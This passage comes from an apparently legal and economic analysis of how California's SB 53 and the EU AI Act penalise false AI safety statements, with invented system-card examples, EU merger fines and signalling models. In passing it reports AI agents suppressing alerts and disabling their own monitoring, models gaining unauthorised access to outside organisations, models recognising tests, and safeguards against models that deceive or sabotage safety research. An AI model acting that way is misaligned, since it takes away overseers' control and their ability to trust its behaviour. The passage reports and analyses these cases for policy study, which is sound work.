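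Most of these errors make a model look safer than it is, and developers have known about them for some time, which affects what a court should count as reasonable. A developer writing in 2026 can hardly claim surprise that a model might recognise that it is being tested. It could reasonably write "we could not get the model to do this in 20 attempts", but "the model cannot do this" would be harder to defend on the same evidence.

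### Five invented statements

The following five statements and the facts around them are invented. Suppose a large frontier developer publishes all five statements in a system card.

#### "We found no evidence of dangerous biological capability"

The developer trained a version of the model to refuse questions about biology, asked it 40 textbook questions, and counted every refusal as a wrong answer. The sentence is literally true. To show that it was misleading, the Attorney General would have to prove that readers would assume a serious investigation, that the developer had not carried one out, and that the difference was material. These facts are close to the U.S. Supreme Court's example of the company that never consulted a lawyer. If the card described the questions and the refusals, however, readers could see how little the result showed, and the case would be much weaker.

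The developer's staff may well have believed the statement, so the exemption would depend on whether it was reasonable. The Attorney General could point to Anthropic's use of long virology tasks and expert trials to show that other companies do far more testing. An internal warning that the model's refusals had spoiled the test would be stronger evidence because it could also undermine the claim of good faith.

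#### "Misalignment risk is low"

If a developer stated that the risk from misalignment was "low", the Attorney General would first have to show that the statement concerned catastrophic risk, because misalignment also includes minor misbehaviour. It would also be hard to show that the risk was not low, because no agreed scale separates a low risk from a moderate one. Even a disaster would not prove the statement false, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

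The Attorney General's best case would rest on internal records. If the executives who approved the card had privately called the risk high, the developer did not hold the opinion it published and could not claim good faith. If they believed the statement but most of the researchers who had studied the risk disagreed, the card might have misled readers about the statement's basis. One dissenting researcher would not be enough, just as one junior lawyer was not enough in the Court's example. Without such records, the developer would probably win. Its position would be weaker if its framework defined "low", because the Attorney General could compare the evidence with the definition.

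#### "The model passed these eight safety tests"

A model card might truthfully list eight tests that the model passed but omit a ninth that it failed, which measured whether it could disable its own monitoring. Whether the card is misleading would depend partly on how it presents the list. Under the heading "Results of our catastrophic-risk assessment", the list would imply that it was complete and would probably be a half-truth. If the card called the eight tests "selected examples", the developer could argue that it had merely stayed silent about the ninth, but that argument might fail if it had selected only the passes.

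The Attorney General would need evidence that the ninth test existed and that its result would have changed how readers saw the other eight. A developer that knew about the failure and left it out to reassure people could not claim good faith. A developer would have a better defence if its engineers had found and recorded a fault in the test before they saw the score. If the framework required an assessment that included the ninth test, the developer could also be liable for an incomplete report, whatever it believed.

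#### "The model cannot complete a network intrusion without human help"

The developer tested this claim thoroughly, and it was correct for the model and tools available at release. A month later, outside researchers connected the model to new software, and it broke into a test network on its own. SB 53's exemption depends on whether the statement was reasonable when the developer made it, so the later result does not by itself create liability. The Attorney General would have to show that the developer already had signs of the problem or had skipped an obvious test.

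The harder issue is whether the developer must correct the card. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, but does not expressly require developers to correct an old report when new evidence appears. Federal courts disagree about when securities law requires companies to update statements that were true when they made them. A developer that leaves the old card online would therefore have an arguable defence. If it repeated the claim in a sales presentation after learning of the intrusion, it would be making a new statement, and the exemption would almost certainly not apply.

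#### "We monitor all internal agents"

Suppose a developer states that it monitors all the agents it runs for its own research, but 300 of the 10,000 are not connected to the monitoring system. The statement is a claim about present fact, and one unmonitored agent is enough to make it false. The Attorney General would still have to prove that the error was material. It might not be if the 300 agents could only sort old documents, but it almost certainly would be if they could edit the next model's code. The developer might also argue that "monitor" meant keeping logs, not having someone review them.

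An author who relied on a recent list of all agents, with no reason to doubt it, would have a good defence under the exemption, but one who simply assumed that everything was connected would not. Agents may also interfere with monitoring themselves, which could make a developer's statement about monitoring false even if no employee had switched anything off. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

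### Which statements the law can discipline

The law works best on claims that can be checked against the company's records, such as how many agents the developer monitored, which tests it ran or whether it followed its own procedure. A court can judge these claims from logs and messages without deciding how dangerous the model is. The law can also penalize incomplete lists of results, provided that somebody finds the missing result.

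A penalty for false or misleading statements has much less effect on overall judgments such as "the risk is low" than on specific factual claims, and almost none on vague assurances. A judgment can usually be penalized only on the evidence behind it, which includes what the developer had investigated and what its own staff believed. A careful forecast that turns out to be wrong is exempt.

The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a company can avoid liability for a misleading opinion by disclosing the basis for the opinion or by making clear how tentative it is. A developer that disclosed the basis would have to publish more about its tests, but it could instead add a phrase such as "with some uncertainty", which would give readers no further evidence.

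## What the European Union can fine

The European Union's main penalty for false information applies to what a developer tells its regulator, mostly in confidence. People who read a public system card therefore benefit from the rule only indirectly, if at all. California's bans, by contrast, apply to anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, to any audience.

The rule is part of the EU's AI Act and applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that put models capable of a wide range of tasks on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these providers through its AI Office. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53.

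### From a question to a fine

The process usually starts when the European Commission requests information from a provider under Article 91 of the AI Act. The Commission can ask for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, and for any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must give a deadline and warn the provider about the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they write.

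The European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists four grounds for fining a provider. One is failing to comply with a request under Article 91 or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The others are breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a measure the Commission requested, and refusing the Commission access to a model for testing. Every ground requires intent or negligence.

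The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

It is not entirely clear which false statements the information ground covers. It may cover only answers to a request under Article 91, or also what a provider sends the Commission unprompted, such as a serious incident report. The grammar slightly favours the broader reading, because the reference to Article 91 is in the half of the sentence about failing to comply. But Article 91 requires the Commission to warn providers about these fines in its requests. This supports the narrower reading, because it would be odd to require a warning for only some of the statements that can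 cost a company 3% of its turnover.

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days and 50 pages for this response, which must also be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

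False answers to other authorities carry a smaller fine. National regulators supervise many AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them, and notified bodies check some high-risk products before sale. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that under Article 99(5), a company that gives either of them incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover. For the company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €100 million. Article 99(5) will seldom matter for claims in a system card, because the AI Office supervises models and any products their developers build on them. Most of the high-risk rules also don't apply until December 2027, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes.

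### When the false statement is in a system card

The AI Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model. If a provider claimed in a system card that it had tested a model's cyberattack abilities with the best available tools, but had used a much weaker set-up, the Commission would need another legal basis to fine it.

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exceptions for open-source models. The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, that the AI Office can ask to see. It must also inform businesses that build on the model about the model's capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data. A misleading summary would presumably breach the article. Article 53 doesn't require a system card, but a provider that uses one to inform those businesses might breach the article if the card is wrong. The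 businesses can complain to the AI Office.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission could fine the provider in the example for testing badly, and the card would be useful evidence. Article 55 would help the Commission much less if the provider had tested the model well and then misreported the results to the public.

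The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating system cards. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the Act, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office a model report around the time of release. The report gives the results of the risk assessment, describes the safeguards and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must update the report if it later has reason to think this explanation no longer holds.

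The model report must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office therefore gets some raw evidence, which few readers of a system card get, and could use it to spot a test that counted refusals as failures. But rare misbehaviour would probably not appear in so small a sample. If the model misbehaved in 1% of runs, there would be about a 95% chance that none of the five examples showed it.

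The chapter also commits signatories to publish a summary of the model report where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This is the nearest EU equivalent of California's transparency report, and a system card could serve as the summary. But "where necessary" gives the company wide discretion over whether to publish, and breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine. The Commission would have to show that the false summary breached the Act. Article 101 requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, which presumably helps companies that kept them.

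The Commission's simplest route is to ask the provider whether the claim in the card is true and what supports it. A provider that repeats the false claim has supplied incorrect information. One that tells the truth admits that it misled the public, but the AI Act gives the Commission no obvious power to fine it for that. National authorities might act under EU consumer law, which bans misleading commercial practices, if the claim was likely to influence consumers' decisions.

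The public might never learn of the admission. The implementing regulation forbids the Commission to disclose business secrets and other confidential information from fine proceedings, and the Act has similar rules for the Commission's other files. A fine can therefore leave the regulator better informed while the false card stays online. The company still has some indirect pressure to keep the card accurate, because the same staff often prepare both the card and the document for the AI Office. If the company gives the AI Office one figure and the public another, it also creates written evidence against itself, which would interest California's Attorney General if it ever reached that office.

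### Negligence and good faith

The EU's negligence standard and California's good-faith exemption usually lead to the same result, because both exempt honest mistakes by careful developers but not by careless ones.

The EU and California rules place the burden of proof on different parties. The Commission must find that the provider was at least negligent, while a developer in California would probably have to show that its statement was honest and reasonable. On this point the EU rule is more favorable to developers, though the Commission's power to demand internal documents reduces the advantage.

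The EU rule is stricter on other points. Article 101 does not require the error to be material, so even a small one can count, although the Commission must keep the fine proportionate. The information also need not concern catastrophic risk. Most importantly, the Commission can fine a developer for information that is only "incomplete". If it asks for the results of every safety test, and a developer that failed one of nine sends only the other eight, the answer is incomplete. In California, a developer that says nothing about the failed test may have made no misleading statement.

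This advantage depends on how well the Commission writes its questions. If it asked a developer to "describe your main evaluations", the developer could leave out the ninth test and still have a fairly good defence. AI Office staff also have to know enough about a company's testing to know what to ask for.

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the regulation doesn't require the provider to have been at fault. A provider that finds a mistake in an old answer therefore has some reason to correct it.

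### The first requests

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that for models on the market before August 2025, the powers start only in August 2027.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the first batch must have gone out earlier, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported it on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators,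 the handling of outsiders' safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. Other requests concerned copyright and training data. In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies had received requests about safety and twenty about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, though earlier reports gave more than 30 for copyright alone.

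Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU merger law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request but can be fined for answering it falsely, and it must reply only if there is a formal decision. Mondaq describes the same two steps for AI products that the AI Office supervises. The rules for AI models are less clear. Article 101 does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions, and the German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), called the requests binding. Euractiv, however, reported that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can fine it for not responding only after sending a new one. If Euractiv is right, a company with something to hide can delay a fine by not responding instead of giving a false answer, for which it could be fined at once.

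Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. The requests followed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, the AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. This suggests that the documents did not answer the regulator's specific questions, though they were not necessarily false.

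Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes four members of the European Parliament who argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. A Commission spokesman replied that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. If the lawmakers are right, a provider could refuse to answer some questions about internal tests, which are the tests outsiders know least about.

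By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine or formal finding of a breach by a general-purpose AI provider. It was still reviewing replies in October, and as Arab48 points out, a request does not establish that anyone broke the law. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind. The AI Office also has only about 125 staff. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, told the news agency AFP that this was nowhere near enough.

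### Three false answers in merger cases

The Commission has long fined companies for false answers in merger reviews. Companies planning a large merger must describe their business to the Commission and answer its questions. Before 2004, the maximum fine for incorrect or misleading information was €50,000. The EU Merger Regulation of 2004 raised it to 1% of turnover for each infringement. As under Article 101, the Commission can impose the fine only for intent or negligence. It has applied the new limit in three cases that show how the AI rule might work.

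When Facebook sought approval to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically, and repeated this in reply to a question. Two years later, WhatsApp announced new terms of service that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that the matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for two infringements, which it considered at least negligent. Facebook said that the errors were not intentional. The merger approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if matching were possible.

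General Electric made its false statement in January 2017, when it asked the Commission to approve its purchase of LM Wind, a maker of turbine blades. GE said it was not developing any offshore wind turbine more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model. A third party gave the Commission information showing that GE was offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine. GE withdrew its application about three weeks after filing it and submitted a corrected version. The Commission approved the deal that March but still fined GE €52 million in April 2019, partly because the Commission had needed the same information to assess a merger between two of GE's competitors.

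The Commission allowed the German company Merck to take over Sigma-Aldrich, a maker of laboratory chemicals, in 2015 on condition that part of Sigma-Aldrich's business be sold. Honeywell bought that part. Sigma-Aldrich hid iCap, a closely linked packaging project that it might otherwise have had to sell as well. The Commission learned of iCap only after it had approved the merger, apparently from Honeywell's side. In May 2021, it fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million for three infringements, one in the form describing the business for sale and two in replies to questions.

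| Company | Fine | Approximate share of yearly turnover | From false statement to fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | €110 million | 0.44% | 2 years 9 months |
| General Electric | €52 million | 0.05% | 2 years 3 months |
| Sigma-Aldrich | €7.5 million | 0.36% | about 6 years |

The percentages for Facebook and GE are based on turnover in the year before the fine. Sigma-Aldrich's is based on its sales in 2014, its last full year as an independent company. Its fine was only about 0.04% of the whole Merck group's 2020 sales. All three fines were well below the maximum. Facebook, which admitted the facts and cooperated, paid less than a quarter of the 2% maximum for its two infringements. An AI provider that supplies false information would probably also pay less than the 3% maximum.

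In all three cases, the Commission needed more than the company's answers to discover the falsehood. Facebook's own product announcement revealed it. GE had to show its new turbine to customers in order to sell it, and Sigma-Aldrich's project concerned a business that was getting a new owner. Commercial plans tend to become visible when a company carries them out. In a merger review, the Commission also routinely questions customers and competitors, who know the market well and sometimes want to stop the deal.

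Some false statements about AI safety would come to light in a similar way. If a provider tells the AI Office that its agents cannot leave their test environment, and one of them then breaks into another company's systems, the Commission will know which answer to re-examine. But customers cannot tell from what they see whether a model misbehaved in 0.01% of monitored completions or in 0.1%, and competitors are unlikely to know either.

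The AI Office will therefore depend more on employees, outside evaluators and businesses that build on the models. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, both with confidentiality protections. The Commission can also evaluate models itself. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building its own test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on providers' statements.

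The merger cases can't show how often false answers go undetected. The Commission receives several hundred merger notifications a year, so three large fines between 2017 and 2021 could mean that nearly all companies answer honestly, or that the Commission rarely finds out when they don't.

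## What economic models predict about penalties and honesty

Economists typically analyse a statement by an interested party as a report from a sender who knows something to a receiver who doesn't know it but has to act on the report. Here, the sender is a developer that knows how its AI model did in testing, and the receiver is a customer or regulator deciding how far to trust that model. The developer gains if the receiver thinks the model is safer than it is. How much the receiver can learn depends on how much a false statement would hurt the developer and on whether anyone can check it.

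### When talk costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) assumes that the sender can make any claim without penalty and that the receiver cannot check it. The receiver knows how far their interests differ and allows for it. Under these assumptions, the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

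*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) uses a standard numerical example of this. Suppose an AI model's safety is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the developer wants readers to act as if it were 0.1 higher than it is. Readers can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would always add a little. But they can trust a report of "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". Readers who hear "below" act on 0.15, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "above" act on 0.65. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like them to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the reports. Developers with less safe models prefer the lower report and those with safer models prefer the higher one, so all of them tell the truth. If developers wanted readers to act as if safety were 0.25 or more above its true value, readers could learn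 nothing from any report.

A verdict such as "the risk is low" resembles one of these ranges. Lawyers may therefore not be the cause of some of the vagueness in system cards, since readers might not believe a more precise verdict.

The assumption that lying carries no penalty doesn't hold for AI safety claims, since both SB 53 and older deception law punish it. Readers also don't know exactly how far a developer's interests differ from theirs, and those who underestimate the difference will trust the developer's claims too much.

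### When readers can check

At the other extreme, the sender can keep quiet but can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost, so the seller must tell the truth but can be vague, for example by saying there are "at least six". The buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Since buyers assume the worst, every seller does best to disclose the real number.

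Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In Grossman's theory, a compulsory disclosure law adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers disclose everything anyway. If system cards worked this way, a ban on false statements would be enough to make developers disclose everything.

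The assumption that claims can be verified easily and completely fails for AI safety claims. Grossman set aside claims like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" because "best" is too vague to check, and "misalignment risk is low" is too vague for the same reason. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but a person reading a list of eight passed tests can't verify that no ninth test was run.

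The apple buyer also knows that the seller has counted the apples, but a reader of a system card often can't tell whether the developer ran a particular test. A developer that failed the test can therefore say nothing and look the same as one that never ran it. Worse, a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the test. Milgrom suggested modeling a buyer who doesn't know how many facts the salesman has, but did not work out the consequences.

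He did work out what happens when the buyer can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. If a developer ran nine tests and its summary gives only three scores, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a sensible reader should assume the other six were 0.7 or lower. Someone reading a news article about a 200-page card is in roughly this position, but probably won't know how many results are missing, let alone make the deduction.

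Grossman proposed that sellers vouch for qualities nobody can check by offering a warranty against a failure everyone can see. A carmaker that can't easily prove it builds cars well can promise to pay if one breaks down. Such warranties would work poorly for catastrophic risk. Catastrophes are rare enough that a careless developer could make the promise and probably never have to keep it, and a large catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.

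### When lying has a price

Kartik studied the cases in between, where the sender can lie but loses something by doing so, perhaps because an audit might expose the lie. In his theory, doubling an exaggeration more than doubles the loss. Increasing the loss from lying makes statements more informative, but some exaggeration always remains.

Suppose again that the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the two sides' interests differ by 0.25, so that readers would learn nothing from the developer's claims if lying had no consequences. Suppose also that lying reduces the developer's payoff by the square of the exaggeration. Kartik's formulas then imply that a developer whose model is at 0.5 claims about 0.74. Readers expect the exaggeration and correctly infer 0.5. The developer would still do worse by honestly claiming 0.5, because readers would take that to mean about 0.28.

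Developers whose models are above about 0.66 on the safety scale all claim to be at 1, the maximum, so readers can't tell them apart. If the penalty for lying is four times as large, the developer at 0.5 claims only about 0.56, and only the safest tenth claim to be at 1. So a penalty can be useful even if it never produces complete honesty.

How much readers can learn from a claim depends heavily on whether the scale of possible claims has an upper limit. Kartik et al. (2007) found that without a limit, even a tiny cost of lying can be enough for readers to work out the truth in every case, because a bigger claim is always possible. Safety verdicts do have a limit, since a developer can hardly claim more than "very low risk".

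Kartik also let the sender make vague claims, which carry no penalty as long as the truth lies in the stated range. Vagueness doesn't help the sender, because readers respond as they would to a claim of the lowest value in the range. This result depends on readers being as suspicious as Grossman's apple buyer.

Three of Kartik's assumptions fit AI safety claims badly. The first is that the sender knows the truth, but a developer may honestly overestimate its model's safety because its tests were too weak. The second is that the cost of a lie keeps rising with its size, but California's penalty for one violation stops at $1 million however serious the falsehood. The third is that readers discount claims by the right amount, but a hospital manager who takes 0.74 at face value will be wrong by 0.24.

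### Whether the penalty exceeds the gain

In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) explains when people break the law, while the other three theories concern what readers learn. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and money. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment makes the offence less attractive. To deter a company that cares only about the average outcome, the expected penalty (probability times size) must exceed the gain.

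Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of $40 billion would make $20 million more in profit from an overly optimistic statement about its new AI model than from an accurate one. Suppose also that it would keep that money even if caught. If the most it can lose is $1 million for one violation in California, no detection rate would deter it, because it would still be $19 million ahead even if the Attorney General caught every such statement.

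The maximum EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, so a false statement that gains the company $20 million would lose money on average if the chance of being caught were above about 1.7%. That fine would be for a false answer to the European Commission, not a false sentence in a system card, and the Commission's merger fines suggest that the actual fine would be much lower. At the share of turnover that Facebook paid, this company would owe $176 million, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 11% to make the statement unprofitable. At General Electric's share, it would owe $20 million, and even certain detection would only cancel the gain.

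Multiple violations increase the total penalty, but not by much in California alone. For the expected penalty to exceed $20 million, the Attorney General would need to prove more than 20 violations at the full $1 million each if detection were certain, and more than 200 if the chance of detection were 10%. Because New York and Illinois set higher penalties for repeat violations, four violations penalised to the maximum in all three states would cost $24 million. The older Unfair Competition Law might deter more. Under that law, 8,000 violations at $2,500 each come to $20 million, and a court that counted violations by the number of people misled could reach that total quickly.

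Lost reputation could matter far more than any of these state penalties. If exposure would cost the company $400 million in profit, equal to 1% of its turnover, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter the company from misreporting. Adding California's $1 million penalty lowers that threshold only to 4.99%. A state lawsuit could still have a large effect by making exposure more likely and more public. But the $400 million is a guess, and it is far too high if customers don't much care whether a company misreported a bioweapons test.

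| Loss if caught | Amount | Detection rate needed to deter a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | No rate is enough |
| Fine at General Electric's share of turnover | $20 million | Even 100% only breaks even |
| Four violations in each of three states | $24 million | Above 83% |
| Fine at Facebook's share of turnover | $176 million | Above 11% |
| Lost reputation plus one violation in California | $401 million | Above 5% |
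| Maximum EU fine | $1.2 billion | Above 1.7% |

Becker's assumption that a single decision-maker weighs the gain against the penalty also does not fit AI developers well. The people who write or approve a company's statement get only a small part of the gain. A false statement might raise an executive's bonus by $100,000 but lose them $2 million in future pay if it were exposed. That executive should refuse to sign if the chance of exposure is above 5%, even if the company would gain overall. Personal liability can therefore deter with much smaller sums than corporate liability. SB 53 penalises only the company, so the personal risk has to come from other laws or from the employer.

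Becker also noted a common view among people with judicial experience that raising the chance of conviction deters more than raising the punishment. In the arithmetic above, by contrast, doubling either one doubles the expected penalty. If that view is right, money spent on finding false statements would deter more of them than raising the maximum penalty.

### Why an honest developer might write vaguely

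The predictions so far concern a company tempted to mislead. An honest developer also faces litigation risk, because honest claims can turn out to be wrong. This risk is the chance of being sued or prosecuted over a statement, along with the resulting costs.

Imagine that such a developer has tested its AI model carefully and could write that the model cannot break into a company network without human help. There is a 10% chance that this will prove wrong. If it does, a case follows that costs $5 million to defend and has a 20% chance of ending in a $1 million penalty. The expected cost of the sentence is

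0.10 × ($5 million + 0.20 × $1 million) = $520,000.

Defence costs make up $500,000 of that and the penalty only $20,000. These numbers are invented too, and the assumption that every wrong claim leads to a case is pessimistic. If only one in ten did, the expected cost would fall to $52,000.

The developer could instead write that it considers the model's cyber risk acceptable. If this sentence has a 1% chance of leading to an equally expensive case, its expected cost is $52,000, which is $468,000 less than that of the specific sentence. The developer will choose the vague sentence unless being specific is worth more than $468,000 to the company. In general, a developer will be vague when being specific adds more to its expected litigation costs than the developer itself gains from it.

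For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, $468,000 is about six minutes' revenue, but a system card can contain hundreds of specific claims. If 200 of them carried this risk separately, the total would be about $94 million, though one lawsuit would probably cover many claims at once and cost much less. The developer may also gain very little from any one sentence. Most of the value of a precise account of a cyberattack test goes to outside researchers and the public, who don't pay for it, so a company lawyer who proposes deleting the sentence may meet little resistance.

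Defence costs make up most of the honest developer's expected cost, so a moderately higher maximum penalty has a limited effect. At the $10 million maximum that California's legislature dropped, the expected cost of the specific sentence would be $700,000, about a third more than at $1 million. But with a $1.2 billion fine and the same 20% chance of losing, it would be $24.5 million, and hardly any sentence is worth that. A fine big enough to stop a liar who is rarely caught could therefore frighten honest companies into using boilerplate, standard wording that could appear in any company's document. This danger shrinks if courts rarely penalise honest developers. If the chance of losing were 0.1% instead of 20%, the expected cost would be $620,000 even with the $1.2 billion fine.

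A good-faith exemption is supposed to do this, but its effect depends on when it applies. Suppose it cuts the honest developer's chance of a penalty from 20% to 2%. The expected cost falls only from $520,000 to $502,000, because the developer still has to pay lawyers to prove that it was honest and reasonable. If the exemption instead ended the case early, for $500,000 and no penalty, the expected cost would be $50,000, slightly less than that of the vague sentence. SB 53's exemption probably works more like the first version, because whether a statement was reasonable depends on evidence, and a court can seldom settle that at the start. The Attorney General's office could help by not suing when the developer's records show careful work.

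A duty to be specific also changes the developer's choice, by making vagueness risky. If the vague sentence broke such a duty and the developer had an 80% chance of losing any case over it, a case would cost $5.8 million on average. The specific sentence would then be cheaper if the chance of a case were above about 9%. That chance could well be high, because anybody can see that a sentence is vague, while exposing a false one usually takes inside evidence. New York's requirement that frameworks explain each topic "in detail" moves towards such a duty. California's duty to summarise results is weaker, since a summary can be short.

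The developer can also cut its risk without becoming vague by reporting only that the model failed in 20 attempts. If that narrower statement had a 2% chance of being wrong, its expected cost would be $104,000. Readers would lose the company's conclusion but have evidence to draw their own. More testing, presumably the response lawmakers hope for, also helps. Spending $200,000 to halve the 10% chance of error would cut the expected cost by $260,000 and make the conclusion more reliable.

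Economists have studied this choice in advertising, where firms may not know how good their own products are. Corts (2014), in *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising*, considered firms that know only how likely their product is to be good and must pay for a test to find out whether it is. A firm with good prospects may make what Corts calls a "speculative claim" without testing. Such claims are sometimes false, but buyers can still learn from them which firms have good prospects. Corts concluded that the best penalty may therefore be limited rather than as large as possible. Rhodes and Wilson (2018), in *False advertising*, likewise found conditions under which the best policy permits some false advertising.

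That argument is weaker for catastrophic risk, because a wrong guess mostly harms people other than the buyers, and the harm may be enormous. Corts (2013) offers a more useful result here. It compared a ban on false claims with the same ban plus a duty to have evidence before making a claim, and found that the added duty left buyers better informed in many circumstances. SB 53's reasonableness test comes close to such a duty for statements that turn out to be false, but it does much less about untested claims that happen to be true.

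### The two missing numbers

The calculations depend on the chance that someone detects a false statement and the amount a developer gains from making it, and no theory can supply either number.

Enforcement records don't reveal the detection rate, for the same reason that the merger fines don't. A better estimate would require independently checking a random sample of statements against the developer's own records.

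The gain is just as hard to measure, because nobody observes how the company would have done with the accurate version. It might be close to zero if customers ignore the safety chapters, or far above $20 million if a frank assessment would have delayed a release. With a $1.2 billion fine, deterring a $2 million gain requires a detection rate of about 0.17%, while deterring a $200 million gain requires about 17%.

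The false statements that would benefit a developer most may also be hard to detect. A developer has most to gain from misstating a result serious enough to delay a release, and outsiders are unlikely to find out if that result comes from an internal test.

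## Accusations and lawsuits over AI safety statements

No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI developer made a false statement about catastrophic risk. So far, a small watchdog group and state attorneys general, who can demand documents, have made a handful of accusations. These show which statements get developers into trouble and where the evidence comes from. Like the European Commission's merger fines, they can't show how often false statements go unnoticed.

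### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026.

OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. It had no definite evidence that the model reached this level, but couldn't rule it out. The framework requires special safeguards for such models in case they deceive people or sabotage safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

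Most of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the card, it explained that it monitored the models its staff used only after the fact, which could not prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report". OpenAI added in a note that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. The wording might seem to require the safeguards for any High cyber model used inside the company, but OpenAI had meant to require them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

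OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI had admitted in the card that it had no robust test for this ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI therefore couldn't know that the model lacked it, especially since a weaker predecessor already led rankings of how well models complete tasks on their own. Gallagher, who works for the Midas Project, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

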